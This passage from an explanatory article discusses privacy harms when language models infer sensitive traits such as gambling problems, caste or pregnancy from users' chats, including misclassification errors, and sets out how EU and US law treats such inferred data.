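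- **Exposure.** The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the retailer Target had used purchases of about 25 products to estimate which customers were pregnant, so that it could send them coupons. Anyone else who saw the coupons might have guessed the reason. Simchon and colleagues mention a 2017 report that Facebook had technology to identify teenagers who felt "worthless" or "insecure", though it apparently never offered this to advertisers.

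Political campaigns can also use group membership to discourage people from voting. The conclusion of a 2026 paper is also its title: *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. Such a campaign needs only a rough idea of which group each person belongs to.

### Harm from wrong guesses

The 98,000 people wrongly flagged as problem gamblers could suffer as much as those flagged correctly. If a lender used the list, it might refuse them a loan without saying why, and they would have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Several lenders using similar models could make the same mistake about the same person. If a provider used the classifier to decide whom to offer help, the 4,000 problem gamblers it missed would not be offered any.

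These errors may also mostly affect particular groups, as they did when Llama misclassified women as men and Nigerians as Americans. Zaman and Garimella had caste data on their Indian volunteers but chose not to test whether a model could guess caste, because they feared the test might legitimize automated caste profiling. Even an incorrect guess about caste could expose someone to discrimination.

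### How the law treats inferred data

In European law, a guess about an identifiable person is generally personal data, even if it is wrong. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that opinions and assessments can be personal data, and in 2022 that special protection extends to information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait. The 2022 case concerned the publication of a partner's name, from which readers could infer a person's sexual orientation. A company that infers a user's illness or religion from chats therefore usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal exception.

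People can also demand that a company correct mistakes in its data about them, but this right is harder to apply to probabilities. If a company records that someone has a 14% chance of having a gambling problem, it could argue that the record is accurate even if the person has never gambled.

The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a company makes entirely by computer. In 2023, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sells a risk score inferred from chats might fall under the same rule, even if somebody else makes the final decision.

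Sanitised logs are a harder case because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Zaman and Garimella criticise the assumption that removing names and explicit statements makes conversations safe to share. They cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law overlooks the risks of inferred data. A log could arguably be anonymous even if someone can infer its author's age and country, as long as they can't identify the author.

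In the US, protection depends more on who makes the guess, what they use it for and where the user lives. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but generally not an ordinary chatbot that infers an illness from a user's questions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when a company sells information about someone's character or way of life for decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. It gives people the right to dispute errors, which would help those wrongly flagged as gamblers if they found out.

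Some state privacy laws explicitly cover inferences. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. In 2022, California's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences when a consumer asks for them, including those it generated itself, but doesn't have to reveal trade secrets about how it made them.
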